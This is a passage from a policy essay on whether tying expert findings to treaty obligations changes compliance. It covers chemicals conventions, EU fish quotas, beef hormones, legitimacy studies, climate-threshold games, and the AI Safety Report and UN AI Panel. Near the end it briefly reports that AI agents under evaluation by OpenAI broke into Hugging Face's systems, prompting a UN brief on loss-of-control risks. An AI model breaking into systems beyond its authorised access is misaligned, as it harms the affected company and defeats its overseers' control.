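Parties to the Rotterdam Convention have failed to list chrysotile asbestos at ten consecutive conferences. The convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page records the first nine attempts, in 2006, 2008, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2023. At the tenth, in Geneva on 7 May 2025, six parties objected and the conference deferred the matter again. The next conference is tentatively scheduled for 19 to 30 April 2027 in Panama City, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

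The objectors have changed. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). In 2023 they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, according to the anti-asbestos campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen in *UN Convention Defiled*. Delegates who signed the *Declaration on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2011) complained that the reasons for blocking the listing were unrelated to the treaty's criteria.

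Canada's last chrysotile mines stopped production in 2011, and in 2012 the government announced that it would no longer oppose listing chrysotile. The experts' recommendation had not changed since 2005, but Canada no longer had an industry to protect.

Although the treaty's wording is mild, the economic cost of listing to objectors is hard to judge. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and Argentina argues that private certifiers then refuse its farmers' produce. According to the draft report of the 2025 conference (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), supporters of listing replied by citing a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects pesticide prices or trade. Observers added that major certifiers had already classed many of these chemicals as hazardous before any listing. Asbestos producers may have more to fear than pesticide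 users, because customers who receive an official warning about asbestos can switch to another roofing material.

The parties have tried to end the deadlock. In 2023 a proposal to create a separate annex for blocked chemicals, binding only on countries that ratified it, narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. Two years later Kazakhstan, one of the countries blocking chrysotile, proposed removing any item from the agenda after three unsuccessful meetings. Several parties replied that three failures should lead to a vote instead (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*). Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal.

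Continued negotiation sometimes overcomes objections to a listing. In 2025 the last objectors dropped their opposition to listing the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion, about ten years after the parties had begun to consider them. Governments whose farmers used these pesticides had held up the listings, whereas Earth Negotiations Bulletin finds that producer countries are responsible for almost all the remaining deadlocks. The parties deferred the other eight chemicals on the agenda to the next conference.

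Chlorpyrifos provides the closest comparison between the two treaties. On 4 May 2025 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention. Four days later, at the same joint meeting, they could not agree to a weaker obligation under the Rotterdam Convention, which was to share information about it when it was traded. Under the Stockholm Convention, a reluctant government could obtain an exemption or opt out, and it knew that the others could outvote it. Under the Rotterdam Convention, it could block the decision by refusing to agree. Mistrust of the experts is unlikely to explain the different outcomes, since governments nominate both expert committees in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the two treaties have slightly different members.

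### Catch advice and fish quotas

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body with 20 member countries, advises governments on how much fish their fleets can catch in the north-east Atlantic and the Baltic. Scientists from national laboratories estimate the size of each stock, other scientists review the work, and a committee with a member from each country issues the advice. For many stocks the advice is a single figure in tonnes, which is easy to compare with what governments then do.

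In the European Union, fisheries ministers set most quotas each December by qualified majority, so no single country has a veto. Since 2013, European law has required fisheries policy to follow the best available scientific advice. It also set 2020 as the final deadline for fishing all stocks sustainably, but the ministers missed it.

According to the European Commission's annual comparisons, ministers set fishing quotas on average 46 per cent above sustainable levels in 2003 and 59 per cent above them in 2005. The excess was 48 per cent in 2009 and fell to 11 per cent by 2012. Using a different method, Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that ministers exceeded the scientific advice in about seven out of ten decisions between 2001 and 2015, by an average of 20 per cent. Ministers had moved closer to the advice before the law became stricter, which suggests that political pressure and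 the poor state of the stocks also influenced their decisions.

Ministers have a reasonable defence in some cases for setting quotas above scientific advice. Boats that fish for haddock also catch cod, so if scientists advise a zero catch of cod, following the advice would close the haddock fishery too. For 2020, ministers allowed small catches of several stocks for which ICES had advised none. An Irish environmental group challenged these quotas, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld them in January 2024. The legal duty to follow scientific advice therefore left ministers some room to weigh that advice against jobs.

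Mackerel is a harder test, because the European Union shares the stock with Norway, Britain, Iceland and the Faroe Islands. They have generally accepted the ICES figure for the total catch but disagree about how to divide it, especially since the fish moved north towards Iceland around 2008. Each can set its own quota. ICES advised a limit of about 577,000 tonnes for 2025 but expected fleets to catch about 755,000. For 2026 it advised only 174,000 tonnes. In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of about 299,000 tonnes, without the European Union. That was roughly half of what ICES had advised for 2025, but about 70 per cent more than it advised for 2026.

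As with the whaling quotas, full compliance might not protect the stock. The mackerel dispute also shows unusually clearly that parties can trust a finding without being willing to accept an obligation, since all sides used the same estimate of the stock and argued about shares.

In 2006 Congress passed a stricter rule for the United States, which bars the regional councils that manage American fisheries from setting a catch limit above the level their scientific advisers recommend. Officials found overfishing in about 17 per cent of stocks of known status in 2007 and about 6 per cent in 2023. The two figures are hard to compare exactly because officials had assessed more stocks by 2023, but the improvement is large. Unlike the countries that share the mackerel, the American councils also have a national government above them that can enforce the limit.

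### Beef hormones

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of governments under the FAO and the World Health Organization, sets international food standards. It relies on a separate committee of scientists who serve as individuals. By the end of the 1980s this committee had concluded that five growth hormones were safe in beef if farmers used them properly. The European Community had meanwhile banned hormones for fattening cattle, and from January 1989 it applied the ban to imports.

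Codex standards were voluntary in 1991, when Codex's member governments rejected the proposed standards for the hormones. The new World Trade Organization (WTO) gave Codex standards legal weight in January 1995. Under its agreement on food safety, a country that follows a Codex standard is presumed to be acting lawfully, while a country that wants stricter protection must justify it with a risk assessment. Codex considered the hormone standards again that July and adopted them in a secret ballot by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

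The United States and Canada took the European ban to the WTO in 1996. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Codex standard did not bind the Community, which could seek a higher level of protection. But the Community had to base its ban on a risk assessment, and most of its evidence concerned the general link between hormones and cancer, not residues in meat. The Community missed the May 1999 deadline to comply. Two months later the WTO authorised annual trade retaliation worth 116.8 million dollars for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars for Canada.

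The Community kept the ban and accepted the penalty. It commissioned new research, and its scientific advisers concluded in 1999 that one of the hormones, oestradiol, could cause cancer. The Community revised the ban on this basis in 2003. When the case returned to the Appellate Body in 2008, the judges could not determine whether the new ban was lawful. They also ruled that the WTO panel should not have consulted two scientists who had helped write the Codex assessments, because the scientists were in effect evaluating criticism of their own work. In 2009 the European Union and the United States settled. The ban remains in force, but Europe agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to reduce and later end its retaliation.

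The WTO raised R, the pressure to comply in the first section's decision condition, by penalizing noncompliance. The penalty was small compared with the political backlash from selling hormone-treated beef to European consumers, many of whom had lost confidence in official food science during the mad cow crisis. Fear of backlash alone does not explain why European governments refused to comply, because they also disputed the finding itself. But they had adopted the ban years before their advisers produced the evidence they later used to defend it.

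### Comparing the cases

| | Strength of the link | Who can stop the result | Cost to objectors | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent pollutants | Strong: experts must review a chemical before parties list it | No single party, though each can opt out | Varies, and exemptions reduce it | Listed the recommended chemicals, often with many exemptions; evidence of compliance is patchy |
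| Chrysotile asbestos | Strong on paper: recommendation leads to a vote-free decision | Any party | Lost sales for producers | Agreed that it met the criteria, then failed to list it at ten conferences |
| European fish quotas | Moderate: ministers must follow the best advice but may weigh other aims | A group of EU ministers; for shared stocks, any coastal state can set its own quota | Lost catches and jobs, soon and in known ports | Moved closer to the advice, but often exceeded it |
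| Beef hormones | Strong but indirect: WTO law gives the standard legal weight | No single country | Political anger at home, or trade retaliation | European Union kept its ban and paid the penalty |

How closely a treaty ties obligations to experts' findings does not predict its results well. The two chemicals treaties both require an expert review, but one is far less effective because governments can block decisions under it. Cost matters in every case, although it is hard to measure separately from how strongly governments object.

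### Does a tighter link give findings more force?

The argument for tighter links is that they make findings harder to ignore. The Rotterdam Convention's committee cannot overcome a veto, but its recommendation puts a chemical on the agenda of each conference, where the objectors have to refuse again in public. The Stockholm Convention goes further, since a government that wants to keep using a listed chemical must usually request an exemption for a stated use and a limited time. The American fisheries law removes the choice to ignore a finding. Even the European Union, which never gave up its hormone ban, had to commission research and accept trade losses for its refusal, neither of which the voluntary standards of 1991 would have required.

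The opposing argument is that governments have more reason to fight over a finding, and over who makes it, once it has legal consequences. Some evidence supports this too. The Stockholm Convention's review committee had to vote on endosulfan, a pesticide that India produced, because the Indian member would not join a consensus. In 2025 two parties blocked the eastern European nominations to the expert committees of the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions, so no new members from that region were appointed. Objectors under the Rotterdam Convention have also changed their arguments. They once conceded that chrysotile met the criteria for listing but still refused to list it. In 2025 Russia denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria, and Argentina and others said the same of iprodione and paraquat. Brazil complained that the review committee kept recommending chemicals on the basis of poor national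 studies.

Some of these criticisms may be right, but their timing suggests that governments have learned that accepting a finding can commit them to obligations. Codex had a similar experience in 2012, when its members approved limits for ractopamine, another drug used to promote growth in livestock, by 69 votes to 67. The European Union and China continued to ban it. A standard that nearly half the voting members oppose may have the same legal status as one adopted by consensus, but it is much less likely to persuade anyone.

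Political pressure has so far damaged the committees' authority more than their findings. The Rotterdam Convention's experts have kept recommending chemicals for listing even when producers defend them, and the Codex scientists did not withdraw their conclusions about hormones. The greater danger is probably to the committees' future membership, since governments can still try to choose who writes the next report even if they cannot change the current one.

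On balance, a formal link between experts' findings and treaty obligations helps when it changes what happens if governments fail to agree. The Stockholm Convention lets a large majority act and gives the rest a limited way to opt out, while the Rotterdam Convention lets a single unwilling party block a decision for everyone. Exemptions have drawbacks, as methyl bromide showed under the Montreal Protocol, but they leave a rule in place that governments can tighten later. A link that only obliges officials to consider a finding, as with the expert alerts under the EU's AI Act, puts less pressure on the experts and gives them less power. None of these designs makes a rule less expensive to follow, and Canada stopped defending asbestos only after its mines had closed.

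## Is there evidence that legitimacy itself makes the difference?

Canada reversed its position on asbestos after its mines closed, which points to a problem for the theory that legitimacy leads governments to comply. Governments that trust an expert panel may well accept stricter rules more often, but they may trust the panel because the rules suit them.

### Trust as a result of willingness

Governments that already want to act are the most likely to commission an assessment, send good scientists and welcome the result. They may also find the report useful at home. *Understanding the use of ecosystem service knowledge in decision making* (McKenzie, Posner and Tillmann, 2014) describes a "strategic" use of knowledge, in which officials promote a particular option or justify views they already hold. Officials who use a report this way have good reason to call it fair.

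Governments that expect high costs have the opposite incentive. Cash and colleagues observe that people who oppose an assessment's implications emphasise uncertainty and disagreement to cast doubt on its credibility. They can attack the assessment's fairness for the same reason, and those complaints are harder to answer because more data cannot show that a panel had the right members.

Talks on the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, suggest that political agreement can come before an accepted process. In a study summarised by Clark and colleagues, Aarti Gupta argues that negotiators had to settle whether there was an environmental problem, and what kind, before they could agree on how to produce and share safety information.

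A hypothetical example shows how misleading the resulting pattern can be. Suppose 100 states consider a rule that is cheap for 50 of them and expensive for the other 50. Forty of the low-cost states call the expert panel fair, but only 10 of the high-cost states do. Whatever they think of the panel, 80 per cent of low-cost states and 20 per cent of high-cost states comply. Then 34 of the 50 states that call the panel fair comply, compared with 16 of the 50 that call it unfair. A researcher who ignored costs would conclude that believing the panel is fair more than doubles compliance, though in this example it has no effect.

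To avoid this mistake, researchers need cases in which the cost changes but the process does not, or the reverse. The two explanations then predict different behaviour:

| | If legitimacy is the cause | If cost is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls, process stays the same | Governments that distrust the experts go on refusing | Governments accept the rule, and their complaints about the experts fade |
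| Process becomes fairer, cost stays the same | Governments that felt excluded now accept the rule | Governments go on refusing, perhaps on new grounds |

Legitimacy and cost could both matter. If real governments behave like the one in the first section's worked illustration, a fairer process will help only when the cost of complying is moderate. In that case, a reform that fails with a very expensive rule could still work with a cheaper one.

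Canada's change of position on asbestos fits the cost explanation, since the experts' advice had stayed the same. India's response to the IPCC's reforms mostly fits it too, since India participated more but still rejected binding limits. DuPont's decision in March 1988 doesn't fit either the cost or the legitimacy explanation well, because it followed new findings rather than a change in costs or in the assessment process.

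None of these histories is a clean test of whether legitimacy itself affects compliance. Cost and process usually change together, outsiders can seldom observe what a government expects a rule to cost, and historians who judge whether a process was fair already know the outcome.

### Paired comparisons

Two chapters in the volume that Clark and colleagues introduce reach different conclusions about the same part of Europe. Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank commissioned. She attributes the differences to how the organisers ran the assessments, from collecting data to producing the final reports.

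The comparison is useful because both countries had recently emerged from communist rule and hoped to join the European Union. But the organisations that commissioned the assessments had different kinds of power over them, since the European Union could offer membership and the World Bank could offer loans. Poland was also richer and further along in its application, and it joined in 2004, three years before Bulgaria. A ministry has more reason to supply good data and attend meetings if it expects to adopt European rules soon, so a better process may partly reflect a stronger wish to comply. Andonova's study concerns responses to assessments, which are an early step between findings and compliance.

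Stacy VanDeveer, by contrast, attributes the growing influence of acid rain reports in the region more to politics than to any change in the assessments. Communist governments fell between 1989 and 1991, and their successors wanted closer ties with western Europe. This roughly matches the first row of the table, where the incentives change but the process does not, and the result supports the cost explanation.

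Even so, the political changes may have affected more than incentives. Scientists in the region could travel and speak more freely after 1989, so they may have come to see the same procedures as fairer. The collapse of heavy industry also made it cheaper to promise lower emissions. VanDeveer's evidence shows that an assessment can gain influence without being reformed, but it is harder to say which of these changes was responsible.

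Wendy Torrance similarly studied why a 1985 assessment from a conference in Villach, Austria, transformed the international climate debate when earlier assessments had not. She examined both the political context and the content of the assessments. Clark and colleagues write that she and VanDeveer both give most weight to context.

Andonova's and VanDeveer's findings could both be right. Politics may determine whether governments in a region pay attention to an assessment at all, and the assessment process may then affect how much each government uses it. If so, organisers can improve how governments receive an assessment but cannot create interest in it.

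Evidence from farming comes closer to isolating the effect of the process, because researchers could change the process themselves. Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata organized workshops in Zimbabwe where farmers discussed El Niño forecasts. They reported in 2005 that farmers who had attended a workshop were more likely to use the forecasts than those who had heard about them in other ways. Farmers who said they had changed their methods in response to the forecasts also had better harvests than usual.

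This is among the best evidence that the way people receive information affects what they do with it. But the workshops also taught farmers what the forecasts meant and how to apply them, so better understanding may explain the result just as well as fair treatment does. Unlike most others, the study measures behaviour, but it does not measure compliance, because the farmers had no obligation to meet.

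*When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* compares how the World Health Organization (WHO) developed policies on two ways of giving children preventive malaria drugs. The 29 interviewees, who included funders, scientists, advisory committee members and WHO staff, viewed one process negatively and the other positively. Because both processes involved the same organisation and disease, the comparison rules out some rival explanations. But the policies concerned different treatments for different groups of children, and people may remember a process more fondly if they liked the treatment involved. The study recorded what participants thought of the processes and did not test whether member governments carried out the policies.

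### Ecosystem-service projects

Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts made the most direct attempt to compare salience, credibility and legitimacy quantitatively in *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (2016). Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water or storm protection. The University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy* calls the paper the first quantitative study of how environmental knowledge affects conservation policymakers' attitudes and decisions.

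The study covered 15 decisions around the world, with outcomes that included new laws to preserve coasts and better protection for species. Scientists used the same computer tool, InVEST, in every case, so differences in method are less likely to explain the results. The researchers surveyed decision-makers about how they saw the scientific knowledge, asked experts to review the cases, and recorded emails, phone calls and meetings between scientists and officials. They then tested which of these factors predicted policy impact.

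Legitimacy predicted impact more often than credibility or salience did. Contact with landowners, businesses and conservation groups also predicted impact better than perceived scientific credibility. Posner's explanation is that officials who saw scientists consult these groups were more likely to regard the knowledge as unbiased and representative of many views.

Fifteen cases are too few to rank the three attributions firmly. Suppose, using invented figures, that the correlation with impact was 0.6 for legitimacy and 0.4 for credibility, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 15 cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would run from about 0.13 to 0.85 for legitimacy and from about −0.14 to 0.76 for credibility. These ranges overlap so much that credibility could easily be more important than legitimacy.

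Adding more cases would not rule out reverse causation, because the study relied on decision-makers' accounts of the knowledge. An official whose government has just passed a popular coastal law may well remember the process as fair. The cases also came from the Natural Capital Project, which took part in the research, and the governments involved had been willing to work with its scientists, so the sample contains few governments that expected the science to seriously harm their interests. Some of the decisions were new laws, so the study covers the acceptance of obligations within a country, but it does not track whether anyone complied with them.

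Other surveys of such projects found less effect on decisions. Dick and colleagues (2018) collected 246 survey responses from practitioners in 27 case studies and found reports of a change in action in about one in eight of the case studies. *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) examined 22 cases in Europe and Latin America and found none in which the knowledge had settled a choice between policies. Close contact between researchers and officials led to some learning in most cases, but competing interests and political agendas were among the obstacles to using the knowledge. The cost explanation would predict roughly this result, since close contact changed what people understood more than what they did.

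*Evaluating the impact of ecosystem service assessments on decision-makers* (Posner, Getz and Ricketts, 2016) has a better design for detecting cause and effect. The researchers used a "difference-in-difference" survey in California, measuring how much the views of people exposed to an assessment changed and subtracting the change among similar people who were not exposed. Decision-makers understood ecosystem services better after the assessment and saw them as more relevant to their work. This is good evidence that an assessment can change beliefs. But the researchers compared having an assessment with not having one, so the result doesn't show whether a less fair assessment would have worked equally well.

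Many studies measure only beliefs because it is hard to show what influenced a decision. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy trials influence politicians, explains that so many factors affect a decision that researchers would struggle to demonstrate the impact of any one piece of knowledge. Asking decision-makers for their views is much simpler, so the study does that instead.

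### Games about avoiding a catastrophe

Laboratory games let researchers hold costs constant and observe whether people keep their promises. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed one around a tipping point, a level of damage beyond which a catastrophe follows. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports results from 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten.

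Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Chips stood for cuts in emissions, and every chip contributed earned each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying any chips, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

When players knew that the threshold was 150, eight groups out of ten avoided the catastrophe. In each of the other two, one player contributed much less than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold itself could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, no group did. Players pledged slightly more on average than when they knew the threshold, 15.8 chips instead of 14.7, but they contributed much less than they had pledged, and the average group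 total was only 77 chips instead of 151.

The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold lowers the value of an extra chip to the player who buys it. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players contribute 15 each, the tenth player loses €15 by contributing fewer than 15, so it isn't worth holding back a chip to save €1. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the 5-cent return, the buyer gains 20 cents from a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, but each player does better to let someone else buy it.

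Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, use this reasoning to predict where cooperation should collapse. An expensive chip is worth buying only if

15 / (width of the range) + 0.05 ≥ 1

which holds when the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. They tested the prediction with five ranges centred on 150, each with ten groups:

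| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The results for the narrowest and widest conditions match those in the 2012 paper so closely that the two papers probably report the same groups. The match should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

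Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. Every group succeeded when players knew the threshold, and uncertainty usually led to worse results. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better science could restore cooperation after a bad start. Their 240 participants in Australia played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player began with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and lost 90 per cent of what they had left if the group missed the threshold.

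When groups knew the threshold was $120, nine in ten reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three in ten contributed that much. Some groups received a warning halfway through the game that narrowed the range. A range of $84 to $156 helped little, and four groups in ten reached $120. With a range of $108 to $132, seven in ten did. The difference between seven groups and three could be chance in such a small sample, but groups given the narrower range clearly contributed more in the second half of the game. Only two in ten of these groups reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe, although it required $22 from each player.

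These games test the effect of scientific findings, not of how fairly they were produced. The experimenters announced the threshold or its range, and the players had no reason to suspect them of favouring anyone. The games show that findings can overcome free riding if they are precise enough and the danger has a sharp threshold. A known threshold can make each player's contribution decisive, so that s, the share of the damage that one party averts in the first section's decision condition, becomes large. This is possible for few real dangers, and Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can remove much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds. They recommend other incentives, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

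These games come closer to measuring compliance than any of the surveys do, because players make pledges and then keep or break them. But the players were mostly students risking small sums, and they had no industries or voters to answer to. A player who broke a pledge faced no penalty beyond the shared loss, whereas a state may face retaliation or a lawsuit.

One related experiment involved fairness in sharing costs rather than the fairness of experts. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which the computer made three poor players contribute the maximum in the early rounds while three rich players contributed nothing. When all six could choose freely, the rich still gave much less than the poor. Groups did far better if players could announce what they intended to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor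 believed them. A credible offer to share the cost more fairly is what helped. Climate negotiators also argue about how to share costs, but a fair scientific process does not provide such an offer.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies examines compliance by states. They give reasonable support to the claim that open, fair processes help people learn from an assessment and use it when doing so is cheap or profitable. The evidence that fairness makes a government accept a cost it would otherwise refuse is much weaker, because the studies that vary the process rarely involve such a cost.

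A modified threshold game could test that claim with students. Every group would receive the same estimate of the threshold and face the same costs. In half the groups, all the players would choose the person who made the estimate. In the others, a player who profited from a low estimate would choose that person. If the groups in which everyone chose contributed more, the fairness of the process would have made the difference. Raising the price of chips would then show whether the effect lasted when cooperation became expensive.

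Survey researchers already run similar experiments with ordinary citizens. They randomly vary which experts advised on an imaginary decision, then ask whether people accept it. Officials would be more informative subjects, especially people who negotiate for governments or handle regulation for companies, but they are harder to recruit and may answer as their employers would want.

Researchers could test whether legitimacy itself makes a difference by asking delegates to rate a new panel before it publishes anything, while they do not yet know what its findings will cost their country. They could then compare governments that face similar costs but gave different ratings, and see which of them accept the resulting rules and keep them. Because the ratings would come first, they could not be a reaction to the findings. The study would take years, however, and other differences between governments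 could still mislead, since researchers cannot randomly assign real governments to fair and unfair panels.

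## How legitimate are the international reports on AI, and to whom?

Governments have already given some evidence of how they regard the two international bodies that assess AI, through their decisions on whom to nominate, how to vote and whether to back the results. The United States voted against the UN AI Panel before the panel had published anything, and declined to back the AI Safety Report after taking part in its earlier editions. Most of the governments that took a position have supported these bodies, though this support has so far required little of them.

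### How the AI Safety Report is made

At the Bletchley Park summit, governments asked for a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. The UK commissioned the report and runs its secretariat with help from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British Crown owns the copyright, but the government gave up control of the content. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that the government had agreed the authors "should have complete independence".

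According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition of their report, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated mainly by governments. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. The "over 100 experts" often credited with the report include these advisers as well as the writers.

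Governments contribute to the reports through the advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative, according to Bengio and colleagues. The 2024 nominees included professors and serving officials. The panel helped to set the scope of that year's report, but the 2026 edition describes its role as "technical feedback only". Governments can object to a sentence but cannot block it, because the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

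An interim report by 75 experts appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The field then moved too fast for an annual schedule, so the team published two shorter updates. The first update, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). The second, on safeguards, followed in November. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

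The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It covers "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN AI Panel.

An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel in 2024, and the department's name appeared on the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition does not list the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, and the department did not explain why at the time. The United States had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the decision may have had little to do with the report's text.

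### The UN AI Panel

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel by a resolution of 26 August 2025. The panel's main task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Its co-chairs also meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, three UN bodies reviewed them before the Secretary-General recommended a list. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations record shows that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members recorded no position.

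Ukraine said it was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, said the panel overstepped the UN's mandate.

The members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and had a report ready three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers benefits as well as risks, from crop forecasting to deepfakes. Military uses are outside the panel's mandate. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to its press release (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page.

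The UN Scientific Panel on AI also writes shorter briefs on urgent subjects. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings.

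The resolution left open how the panel would make its own rules. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and report approval.

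Governments also wanted UN staff to provide only administrative help, because UN agencies compete for money and influence over AI. But the preliminary report credits nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three people from the UN University who helped edit and draft it. These three answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, to protect the panel's independence.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
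|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments and observers nominate authors; elected scientific leaders select them | The chair leads an independent writing team; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair has final responsibility | The members, by broad consensus |
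| Speed | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year between full editions, with two updates | One report a year, plus briefs |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| Ties to companies | Mostly academic and public-sector authors; company experts can comment | Companies review drafts | Four of 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms |

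Neither AI body gives governments control over its findings. Governments vote on who writes the UN AI Panel's report, while their nominees can comment on a draft of the AI Safety Report. A government that cares most about representation may therefore prefer the UN AI Panel, and one that wants its specialists to check the details may prefer the AI Safety Report.

### The United States and China

The American objection to the UN AI Panel is about legitimacy. Newsday reported that the United States objected strongly. The objection came five months before the panel published any findings, so the United States could not yet have found a mistake in them, though it may have guessed what they would say. No western European government joined the United States in voting against the list.

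American support for the AI Safety Report ended although the process had hardly changed. In both 2024 and 2026, the same scientist chaired the report, the same government hosted it, and independent authors controlled the text. The main change was a new administration in Washington. VanDeveer found a similar pattern with acid rain reports. A fairer procedure would probably not have kept American support.

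The reports may also be less salient to American officials, who have other sources. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that a federal testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. A June 2026 executive order also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' early access to some models. A government that can examine unreleased models presumably has less need for a public summary of published research. On credibility, the officials who commented on the 2026 drafts must have thought them worth reading, but their comments are not public.

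The United States has limited contact with the UN AI Panel. Two Americans sit on it in a personal capacity, and a White House adviser spoke at the Geneva meeting where the panel presented its report. She emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

China has taken part in both processes. It nominated an adviser for the AI Safety Report in 2024 and again for 2026, and two Tsinghua University researchers were among the senior advisers. Two of the UN AI Panel's members are Chinese. When the United States called for a vote on the members, Uruguay's representative expressed regret on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries.

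Chinese commentary on the UN report has been favourable. Xinhua, the state news agency, repeated Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm, without disputing it. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the report for basing governance on evidence and for putting developing countries at its centre. It also welcomes the report's attention to Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

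These are not formal statements of government policy, but they suggest that China considers the UN AI Panel legitimate and relevant, and does not publicly dispute its science. China probably considers the AI Safety Report somewhat less legitimate because the British government runs its secretariat. China is also building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Nothing in either report has yet required China to give up something it wants, so its approval is weak evidence of how it would react to a finding that did.

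### Developing countries

The two bodies differ most in their legitimacy among developing countries. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions when it consulted on the agenda for Geneva. Governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but the result fits what developing countries said elsewhere. In a foreword to the 2026 AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that fair access to computing power and data was essential too.

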